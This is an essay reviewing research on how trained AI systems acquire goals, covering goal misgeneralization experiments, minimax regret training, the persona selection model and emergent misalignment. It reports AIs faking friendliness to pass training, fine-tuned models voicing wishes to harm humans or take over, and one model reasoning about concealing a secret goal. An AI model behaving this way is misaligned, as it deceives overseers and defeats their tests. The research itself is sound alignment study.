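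An answer to Christiano from Yudkowsky or Soares is hard to find. The online resources for chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers, but a reader who searched them for a reply to the breeding example reported finding none. Yudkowsky did call Christiano's essay as a whole a solid contribution. A colleague at their institute, MIRI, eventually replied, but warned that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be lukewarm about the reply.

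The colleague gave the example of a tiger, which looks bright orange to humans but not to its prey, which have trouble telling orange from green. Selection hid the tiger only from the animals it hunts. By analogy, training will shape an AI only in the respects that developers know how to check, and the rest can turn out any way at all. Dog breeders started with a familiar animal that could vary only so much, and they still gave pugs and bulldogs trouble breathing. AI developers are shaping something much less constrained.

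Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the tiger example. Selection acted on how visible the tiger was to its prey, and it succeeded completely. How the tiger's colour looks to humans made no difference to that success, so the example gives no reason to expect failure in the respects that developers do care about. A pessimistic conclusion also requires that the traits left unchecked will matter. They mostly don't matter in a pet, but they are much more likely to matter in an AI that controls a civilization's future, because it can act on preferences that never came up in training.

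Unlike a dog bred for friendliness, a scheming AI could fake being friendly to get through training. Christiano accepts this, and disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether researchers can study the problem before it becomes dangerous.

Developers' ability to inspect and correct AIs is a good reason to expect fewer to go wrong, but it is less informative about the goals of those that do. By definition, a misaligned successor is one whose developers' corrections failed or never happened. If they tested it, either its goal passed or they ignored the results. Testing would tend to remove blatant errors and leave subtle ones, which favours near misses. But it would also leave any goal, however alien, if the AI understood the tests well enough to fake its answers.

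### One lifetime of learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that one person's learning is a better comparison for AI training than the evolution of the species. He says evolution influences what people do in two steps. Evolution produces innate drives such as hunger, and those drives then shape a person's desires over a lifetime. He expects developers of future AI to skip the first step because they will write the reward function themselves. He thinks one step is probably better than two but still a problem because, in his view, nobody knows how to write a reward function that would keep the AI from trying to kill everyone.

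Byrnes imagines a minor deity named Ev, who designed humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago, to show what can go wrong in one step. Ev wanted humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gave them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, including an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore. She tested them, made a few adjustments and left them alone. Her humans now explore video games without leaving the house, drink cola, care where Jupiter is in the sky and have strong opinions about tattoos. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take drugs to change it. Ev would have struggled to predict any of this in detail, even though she designed every drive herself.

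Byrnes uses the story to defend Soares's expectation that an AI will care about odd correlates of its training signal, and his defense doesn't rely on natural selection. Most of what surprised Ev still looks related to the drives she installed. Cola is sweet, and a game world is a place to explore. Astrology is harder to trace to those drives, and the drugs show people altering the drives themselves. Someone who knew only the drives could have predicted a good deal about what people would enjoy, but much less about the culture they would build.

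This comparison draws on more cases than the evolutionary one, because billions of people have each lived a life and only one species has discovered natural selection. But all of those people have nearly the same reward system, and it differs from an AI's in important ways. The brain can reward cruelty, lying and cheating, and parents can't switch this off, whereas developers choose what to reward, as breeders choose which traits to select. For this reason, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* favors using both comparisons together.

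People also have innate social drives to fit in and be liked, which Byrnes thinks explain why most people absorb the norms around them. An AI that learns its desires from reward would lack these drives unless someone worked out how to build them in, which is an unsolved problem. So the fact that children usually grow up to share their community's values gives little assurance that such an AI would, even if it saw the same examples.

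### Does the human case add anything?

The case for misalignment doesn't have to rely on evolution. Many goals fit the same training, and which of them an AI acquires depends on the learner, including which goals are simplest for it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepted this argument but thought that humans caring about things other than their genes gave no further reason for concern. He would probably have been more worried about AI if humans had cared only about genetic fitness.

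Garfinkel discusses how evolution shaped human attitudes to killing. On high estimates, the average human ancestor killed about 0.25 people, but those who killed at random often died or became outcasts. Most people today strongly dislike the idea of murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing it. A creature that cared only about fitness would have no such aversion and would kill whenever doing so increased its fitness. Garfinkel found the human result somewhat reassuring but graded it B minus, because the aversion gives way under strong enough incentives, a few people barely have it, and it weakens with methods our ancestors never used, so killing with a drone is easier than killing with a rock. The researcher he was talking to thought even B minus was too generous, because AIs will not face the situations, or have the senses and bodies, that shaped human ancestors.

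The same researcher thought the human case had one clear use, as a counterexample to the claim that the simplest goal to fit the training will always be the one the trainer had in mind. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes about as much. It accepts that a selection process can produce a mind that doesn't aim to maximise whatever the process selected for, but it objects to any stronger conclusion. It compares the argument to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, when there are reports from the war itself. The essay argues that direct evidence about how AIs generalise from their training, however poor, should now count for more than a comparison with apes. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the optimist Simplicia asks the pessimist Doomimir for empirical evidence, and pulls a face at the audience when he brings up evolution again.

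Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the two never meant the evolution analogy to prove their book's conclusion by itself. The book gives other reasons to expect complications, some of which would appear only after an AI had reflected on its goals or built other AIs. This describes the argument's structure fairly, but it means the prediction of alien goals has to rest on those other reasons.

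Some defenders also say the analogy explains facts about neural networks. Networks can fit their training data too closely, as species can adapt too closely to a niche. They can lose old skills when they are trained on something new, as animals lose organs they no longer need. Critics reply that people noticed these parallels after the fact, while ideas from neuroscience have helped researchers design networks. None of these parallels is about the goals a network will have.

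The human case also provides little evidence about the size of the gap, because evolution and gradient descent easily produce different things. A tiny mutation can have an enormous cascade of effects in a growing body, and the complexity of those effects doesn't matter to selection if the animal does well. A neural network has to get from input to output in a fairly small number of steps, and its shortcuts come from patterns in its data. The proxies that evolution could easily reach may therefore not be the ones that training can easily reach. Observing that nearly all the goals that fit the training are strange doesn't help either. *IABIED Book Review* gives a standard example from statistics, in which infinitely many curves pass exactly through a set of points and almost all of them predict new points terribly. Neural networks have just as many bad solutions available, but training usually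 finds good ones.

These differences all describe how humans have trained AI so far, and other civilizations may have done it differently. A species could breed AIs in simulated worlds by keeping whichever ones survived and copying them with small random changes. Those AIs would have drives that helped them survive there, and their engineers might not understand those drives at all. The human case would be a much better guide to a successor bred this way than to one developed from a language model.

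## Which goals do trained agents learn when the intended one is ambiguous?

Experiments on agents trained by gradient descent don't rely on an analogy with evolution. Researchers usually train an agent on a task in which two goals earn the same reward, then change the task so that the goals conflict. If the agent competently pursues the unintended goal, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. Most of these agents are small networks that play simple video games, so they are very different from an AI successor. But the experiments show what kinds of goals training can produce even when the reward contains no mistake.

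### What the training cases leave open

Many goals can fit the same training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the goal an agent learns partly to what its network learns most easily and partly to chance, such as its random initial weights. When the situation changes, an agent may get stuck, which is a failure of capability. In goal misgeneralization, the agent instead keeps the skills that the intended goal requires but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal.

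Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact condition. Suppose U is the intended goal and V is a rival. Training is ambiguous between them if

best(U, s) = best(V, s) for every training situation s

Here best(U, s) is the set of policies (rules that determine what the agent does) that do best by U in situation s. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that pursues V in new situations, even if the results are terrible by the standard of U. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because each case rewards the agent pursuing U and the agent pursuing V equally. The proof doesn't show how likely this outcome is. Real training methods favour some goals over others, and finding out which ones requires experiments.

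The same proof applies to the hypothetical chatbot that might learn to say what its rater believes instead of what is true. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the rater's mistakes in training are predictable, any chatbot that performs perfectly must imitate the rater. That chatbot's goal would be a near miss, because the goal would still be about a human judgement of what is true.

### Coins, cheese and keys

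*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments of this kind. One used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

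Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall at the end of the level by building levels with an end wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the "critic", the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic and the part that chooses the agent's actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

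In another experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. A different agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

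These learned goals relate to the intended ones in different ways. Yellowness is part of the intended goal, because it was one property of the object the agent was supposed to reach. The corner and the rightward direction are features of the surroundings that happened to accompany the cheese and the coin. Collecting keys is a means that the agent came to treat as an end, much as humans treat food and sex.

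Shah and colleagues added five examples, which fit the same categories.

| Task | Intended goal | What the agent pursued | Relation to the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Apples and shields, even with no monsters left | A means |
| Grid with trees | Chop trees slowly enough for them to regrow | Chop trees as fast as possible | A fragment |
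| Coloured spheres | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow another player | A means |
| Arithmetic | Ask for any missing values, then answer | Ask at least one question, then answer | A means |
| Answering users | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when this is harmful | A fragment |

In the monster game, the agent trained on 25-move games in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-move games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-move games didn't make this mistake. The tree-chopper kept learning throughout, and it cleared nearly all the trees before it learned to chop fewer. In a version where trees couldn't grow back from nothing, it drove them extinct and had no chance to recover.

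The sphere-visiting agent had trained alongside an expert that visited the spheres in the right order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a player that chose a bad order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake. The last two rows concern language models. When asked for 6 + 2 after ten examples with two unknowns each, Gopher replied "What's 6?" InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, but this may not be goal misgeneralization, because its human raters may have rewarded such answers.

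Shah and colleagues built many of these examples to demonstrate the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is, but they are more useful for judging how close a proxy can be to the intended goal. Proxies that are fragments of the intended goal, or means to it, are fairly close to it in content. A goal drawn from the surroundings can be easy to name but still far from the intended one, as running right is from wanting coins. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI programmer that comes to want people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code, and steals billions of dollars to bribe them to keep clicking. They consider the details implausible, but the story shows how a successor could learn from human work a goal that no human has as a terminal goal.

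Simplicity may explain why agents learn such goals. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) predict that training moves in stages from simple policies that perform worse to complex ones that perform better. They tested this on a maze with cheese in the top left corner about a third of the time and in a random place otherwise. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed reliably for the top left area, and only later went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the agent would have kept heading for the corner, even though the cheese was usually somewhere else.

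### When rare exceptions are not enough

An obvious remedy is to include some training levels in which the proxy fails. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in 2 percent of levels, and that collecting it is worth 1 point wherever it is. An agent that always runs right, and misses those coins, earns on average

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

An agent that fetches every coin earns an average reward of 1. An agent that runs to the right without pursuing coins earns 0.98. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at the agent that runs to the right.

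The alternative is to train against the worst case. In minimax regret training, an "adversary" (usually another algorithm) searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Regret on a level is the most the agent could have earned there minus what it did earn. The agent that runs right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the end. When the coin is elsewhere, it earns nothing and its regret is 1, the maximum, so the adversary would choose only levels with displaced coins.

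The same contrast holds for an agent that fetches displaced coins with probability p. Its average reward is 0.98 + 0.02p and its worst-case regret is 1 − p. If average reward may fall 0.02 below its maximum, p can take any value, including zero. If it may fall only 0.01 below, the agent can still ignore half the displaced coins. But limiting worst-case regret to 0.02 requires p to be at least 0.98.

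*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. A level is conflicting if pursuing the proxy there can lose reward under the intended goal. Let α be the share of conflicting levels in training, β their share after release, and ε the tolerance, with total reward running from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best average reward in training will pursue the proxy perfectly after release. Its loss under the intended goal will exceed βC, where C is the minimum loss that pursuing the proxy can cause in a conflicting level. By contrast, any policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret loses at most ε after release, whatever mix of levels it meets. This guarantee holds only if the adversary that selects training levels could have chosen those levels.

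The result about averages shows only that training can go wrong. In the original CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Training on the average allows an agent like the one in the worked example, but the actual CoinRun agent seems to have behaved better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found harder cases in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key worlds learned the proxy until about 10 percent of levels were conflicting. In the dish world, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

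Regret-based training usually did better. In the corner world, every version produced the intended behaviour when 1 percent of levels were conflicting, and some did so with even fewer. The most successful version made new levels by editing existing ones and had access to the highest possible score on each level. It was reliable in all three worlds at every share of conflicting levels above zero.

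Developers usually don't know the highest possible score. When the level-editing method had to estimate it from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. An agent seldom reaches a high score by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the method missed levels where regret was high. A method that only replays levels it has already sampled also can't find a conflict that never comes up in them, but one that edits levels sometimes can, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner.

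Even a perfect version of minimax regret training would cover only situations that developers can create and score correctly. A successor's most important situation would be control of a civilization's future, which developers can only simulate in training. Minimax regret would therefore be best at removing proxy goals that fail in ordinary work. It could miss a proxy goal, whether near-miss or alien, that conflicts with the intended goal only after a takeover.

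### Predicting a goal from its training history

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, so a goal from one stage might survive into the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this in small mazes, where each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents learned a single goal each. Another 96 then trained on a further goal, which sometimes shared a colour or shape with the original. To test their predictions, Brown and Young also trained agents with a distracting object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

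Each agent then played 100 games in each of 276 new environments, with a different pair of objects in every environment. The agents' preferences between these objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

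Shape usually attracted agents more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. In effect, agents learned part of the goal, and which part depended on which features the network could easily detect.

Agents also kept pursuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the later stage. When two goals shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to that feature, which limited its attraction to the new goal's other feature. For example, after training on a red diamond, an agent could learn to reach a red cross by pursuing red objects, and it became much less attracted to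 crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young built a simple model to predict these preferences. It describes each agent with ten numbers, although the real networks have 4.8 million weights. From these numbers the model calculates a value v for each object, based on its colour and shape. If that object is the only one in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

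1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The model simulates a training stage by adjusting the ten numbers until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. This also changes the value of other objects, depending on how similarly the network treats them and the goal. The next stage starts where the last one ended.

The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.7 percent of clear-cut cases. This fell to 79.0 percent when Brown and Young compared only the two objects and left out the chance that the agent would reach neither. Both figures come from agents used to fit the model, but its average error was only about 1 percent higher on other agents. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.3 and 71.7 percent on the same two measures. A version that included all the goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so an agent's training history mattered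 a good deal, but the order usually mattered little.

These results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. If they carry over to much larger systems, a successor could keep parts of goals from early training that its creators had meant to replace. This would matter especially for language models, because their training starts with human text.

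### Goals that nobody thought to test for

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose a few simple features they could name and made the agent choose between them. An agent offered a yellow gem and a red line can show that it favours yellow or that it favours lines, but it has little chance to show a goal that nobody had thought of. So the absence of alien goals from the results is only weak evidence that training doesn't produce them.

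The formula that Langosco and colleagues use to infer an agent's goal has the same limitation. It starts with a list of possible goals and gives each a prior probability. It then raises the probability of goals that would make the agent's behaviour likely:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

A goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, so no amount of observed behaviour can make it more probable. When the researchers tried the formula in a grid world, the list had one goal for each accessible square, which was to reach that square. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to earn low reward in the new environment, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how low. The definition can therefore identify a wrong goal without measuring how bad the outcome is.

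Even a feature that researchers can name may not be the one the agent learned. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) returned to the yellow line and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Digital images store the brightness of red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The agents had mostly learned to find the line through one of these channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, agents that relied on green tended to choose the line, while agents that relied on red tended to choose the gem. An observer might conclude that some agents cared about shape and others about colour.

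The channels explained only part of the behaviour. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, perhaps because it had also learned something about shape.

In Brown and Young's model, training on solid diamonds made solid circles more attractive but had almost no effect on hollow diamonds, although a person might well have expected the reverse. These features are easy to describe once found, but finding them took training hundreds of agents in tiny mazes. Researchers can't retrain a frontier AI system hundreds of times to see which of its preferences are accidents.

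Such accidents can also be rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its training levels. Only one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a civilization lost control to a single AI, the goals that most agents learn could be a poor guide to that AI's goals.

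## Does learning from human text give an AI human-like goals?

The agents in those mazes started with random weights and knew nothing about people. A language model has already learned from human writing when post-training begins, and this may limit which goals it can easily acquire. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out a version of this idea, the persona selection model, and credited many earlier writers for the ideas behind it. In their account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Chatbot users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine what the system does.

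Anthropic's short introduction *Persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default and says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Some of this behaviour is useless to everyone. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why post-training would reward this, but it is a natural mistake for a character modelled on people.

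### What an answer reveals about a character

The persona selection model includes a rule for predicting the effects of training. Given a prompt and an answer, ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses this in its strictest form. For a prompt x, an answer y and a possible character c,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

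Here P(c) is the probability, before training on this example, that the Assistant is character c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that c would answer x with y. Marks and colleagues think real training resembles this calculation but doesn't follow it exactly.

Suppose a user asks for ordinary code, and the training answer contains a security hole the user didn't request. The numbers below are made up.

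| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the hole unasked | Probability after an unrequested hole | Probability after a requested hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 20% | 98% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

An honest programmer hardly ever adds a security hole unasked, so a single example raises the probability of the malicious character from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2. If the user had asked for the hole, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would have been equally willing to write it, and the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

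The rule also applies to stranger results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for example giving the number of US states as 38.

### From insecure code to villainy

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

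*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. In later experiments, it was also absent when the prompt simply asked for insecure code. The insecure code was essentially the same as the code that had produced the effect, but it no longer suggested that its author meant harm.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on incorrect answers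 about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar number of correct answers about health worked almost as well. This is easier to explain if training on insecure code had switched the model to a character it had already learned than if it had built new goals.

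A critic of the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so an AI that became careless without becoming malicious would also have seemed to confirm it. A defender replied that many of the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them give every user of the computer access to a file, although nobody asked for this. The theory also predicts only that malice will become more common, and the fine-tuned models still express it rarely. The reply is convincing about this experiment, but the theory would have stronger support if it had predicted such results in advance.

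### Finding characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o for the source of its malicious behavior. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of thing. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on incorrect answers. They then strengthened each of these in the original model, a technique called steering, to see whether the model became misaligned.

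Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest control over misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made those models less misaligned. Many of the other leading features involve sarcasm, such as joke advice that recommends the opposite of common sense.

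In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers, without showing it examples of them. The model again became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Since a reward is just a number and carries little information about how to be evil, they suggest that training drew on something the network already represented.

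*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features back to human writing. In four models with public weights, fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

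Chen and colleagues (2025) had a simpler way of locating a trait. They recorded a model's internal activity under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, then subtracted one average from the other:

evil vector = average activity when evil − average activity when kind

Adding this "persona vector" to the model's activity makes its behavior more evil, and subtracting it makes its behavior less so. Marks and colleagues point out that the activity shifts along the same vector whether a prompt or training has made the model evil, as one would expect if training selects a character much as a prompt does. The vector can also be split into parts that represent things such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, all of which are common in human writing.

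In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the Assistant belongs among the characters a model can play. They had three open models each play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, giving 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role, then found the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was almost the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The Assistant was very close to the consultants' end.

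This direction exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained models towards its Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. So the Assistant seems to have inherited much of its character from helpful humans and to have learned only later that it was an AI. Pushed the other way, a post-trained model playing an economist stopped identifying as an AI and claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

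Post-training only loosely keeps a model in its Assistant character. Models stayed in character while helping with code, but drifted during conversations with distressed users or about the nature of AI. The further they were from the Assistant, the more often they answered harmful questions, though a model playing a demon did so more often than one playing an angel at a similar distance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that some characters are stable regions to which a model tends to return. We could infer much about a successor's long-term goals from its character only if that character were stable in this way.

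Emergent misalignment may not be entirely a change of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To test this, it proposes repeating the training while preserving the original model's answers in each role, then checking whether the Assistant still becomes harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a character-based explanation but acknowledges two rival accounts that don't involve personas. Even if there is a new character, it may be nasty in conversation without having any large-scale goals. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

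### Stories about good and bad AIs

If the Assistant draws on the AIs in its training text, changing what people write about AI should change how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four fairly small language models on different text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

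Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
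|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations they hadn't described, while bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model guessing between the two options would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent is hard to interpret.

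All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs still chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about bad AIs now chose it less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though adding the bad examples later in pretraining did cause a lasting increase in misalignment. Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs produce a more malign assistant.

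The experiment is good evidence that human writing about AI affects what a model expects an AI to do. It is weaker evidence about terminal goals, because Tice and colleagues deliberately wrote misaligned options, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different goals. A model could choose them whether its terminal goal was revenge or making paperclips.

### Vices, villains and paperclips

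Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in misaligned AIs to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment, rather than from unpredictable alien drives. For example, if an AI believed that people had made it do menial work without its consent, the network might predict that the Assistant would want revenge, because a human character in that position might. This could happen whether or not the AI had any feelings.

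Goals like these would be close to human values in origin and, to some extent, in content. Megalomania is an exaggerated form of the common wish for status and control, and revenge is a distorted form of fairness. These are near-miss goals by the definition used here. That is no reason to expect a good outcome, because human writing depicts torturers as well as nurses, and an AI can learn to imitate either.

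The characters an AI learns from human text also include fictional AIs, whose goals need not resemble anything people value. When Claude Opus 4 completed a thought about its secret goal with "making paperclips", it then planned how to hide that goal. It reasoned that nobody could detect the goal as long as it kept the conversation on the user's needs, then gave a normal, helpful answer. The secrecy, like the paperclips, is part of the stock character. Marks and colleagues also report that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

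An AI can say it has an alien goal much more easily than it can pursue one for years. But a successor that took such a role seriously would have an alien goal learned from human writing. The persona selection model therefore allows for any alien goal that people have written about. It counts mainly against goals that no one has described, such as a liking for some pattern that has no name.

A language model built by another species would presumably draw on the characters in that species' writing, including its villains and the machines in its stories. One commenter on the persona selection model expected a language model trained on alien text to have more in common with Earth's language models than with the aliens, since both kinds of model would write whole programs in one go without getting tired and would forget everything between sessions. Another replied that a model trained on Klingon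 writing, unlike one trained on English, could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma, because it would have learned nothing about humans. The second point seems more important for the question of near-miss goals, because a species' values are more likely to show up in its AIs' goals than in how they work.

### Behaviour that no character would show

AI assistants also make mistakes that seem unlike those of any human character. Some have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was wrong, then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of apparent nonsense that make a model agree to harmful requests.

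Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network performing the Assistant poorly, as an author might write a character poorly. An author who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. For 3 + 5, they suggest that the network had two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. They compare the nonsense strings to getting the author drunk.

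These explanations are plausible, but similar ones could excuse almost any behaviour that doesn't look human. Researchers could still test the persona selection model's narrower claim that an assistant's intentions will be human-like even when it carries them out badly. An AI that competently pursued an aim no character has ever had would be evidence against that claim, but a failure to count letters would not.

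Present methods might miss an alien aim. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that form later, so researchers may find characters because they can recognise them. Chen and colleagues' method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so it can't look for a trait that nobody can describe. Lu and colleagues got their list of roles from another language model. Wang and colleagues trained their tool on pretraining text and counted answers as misaligned if they were malicious, illegal or unethical. They also replaced incoherent answers, which might have included some that expressed an alien aim.

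Human text may also shape an AI's behaviour in ways that don't depend on its character. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) gave AI agents tasks with the same underlying structure but different settings, such as a hospital, an IT department and a criminal investigation. The setting explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona in the prompt. These personas were temporary, and may matter less than a character that developers have trained into the model. Still, the result suggests that a model imitates kinds of story as well as kinds of people. Marks and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the Assistant sincerely means to help while the network is predicting a story about a good character who becomes corrupt.

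### Does an actor share the character's aims?

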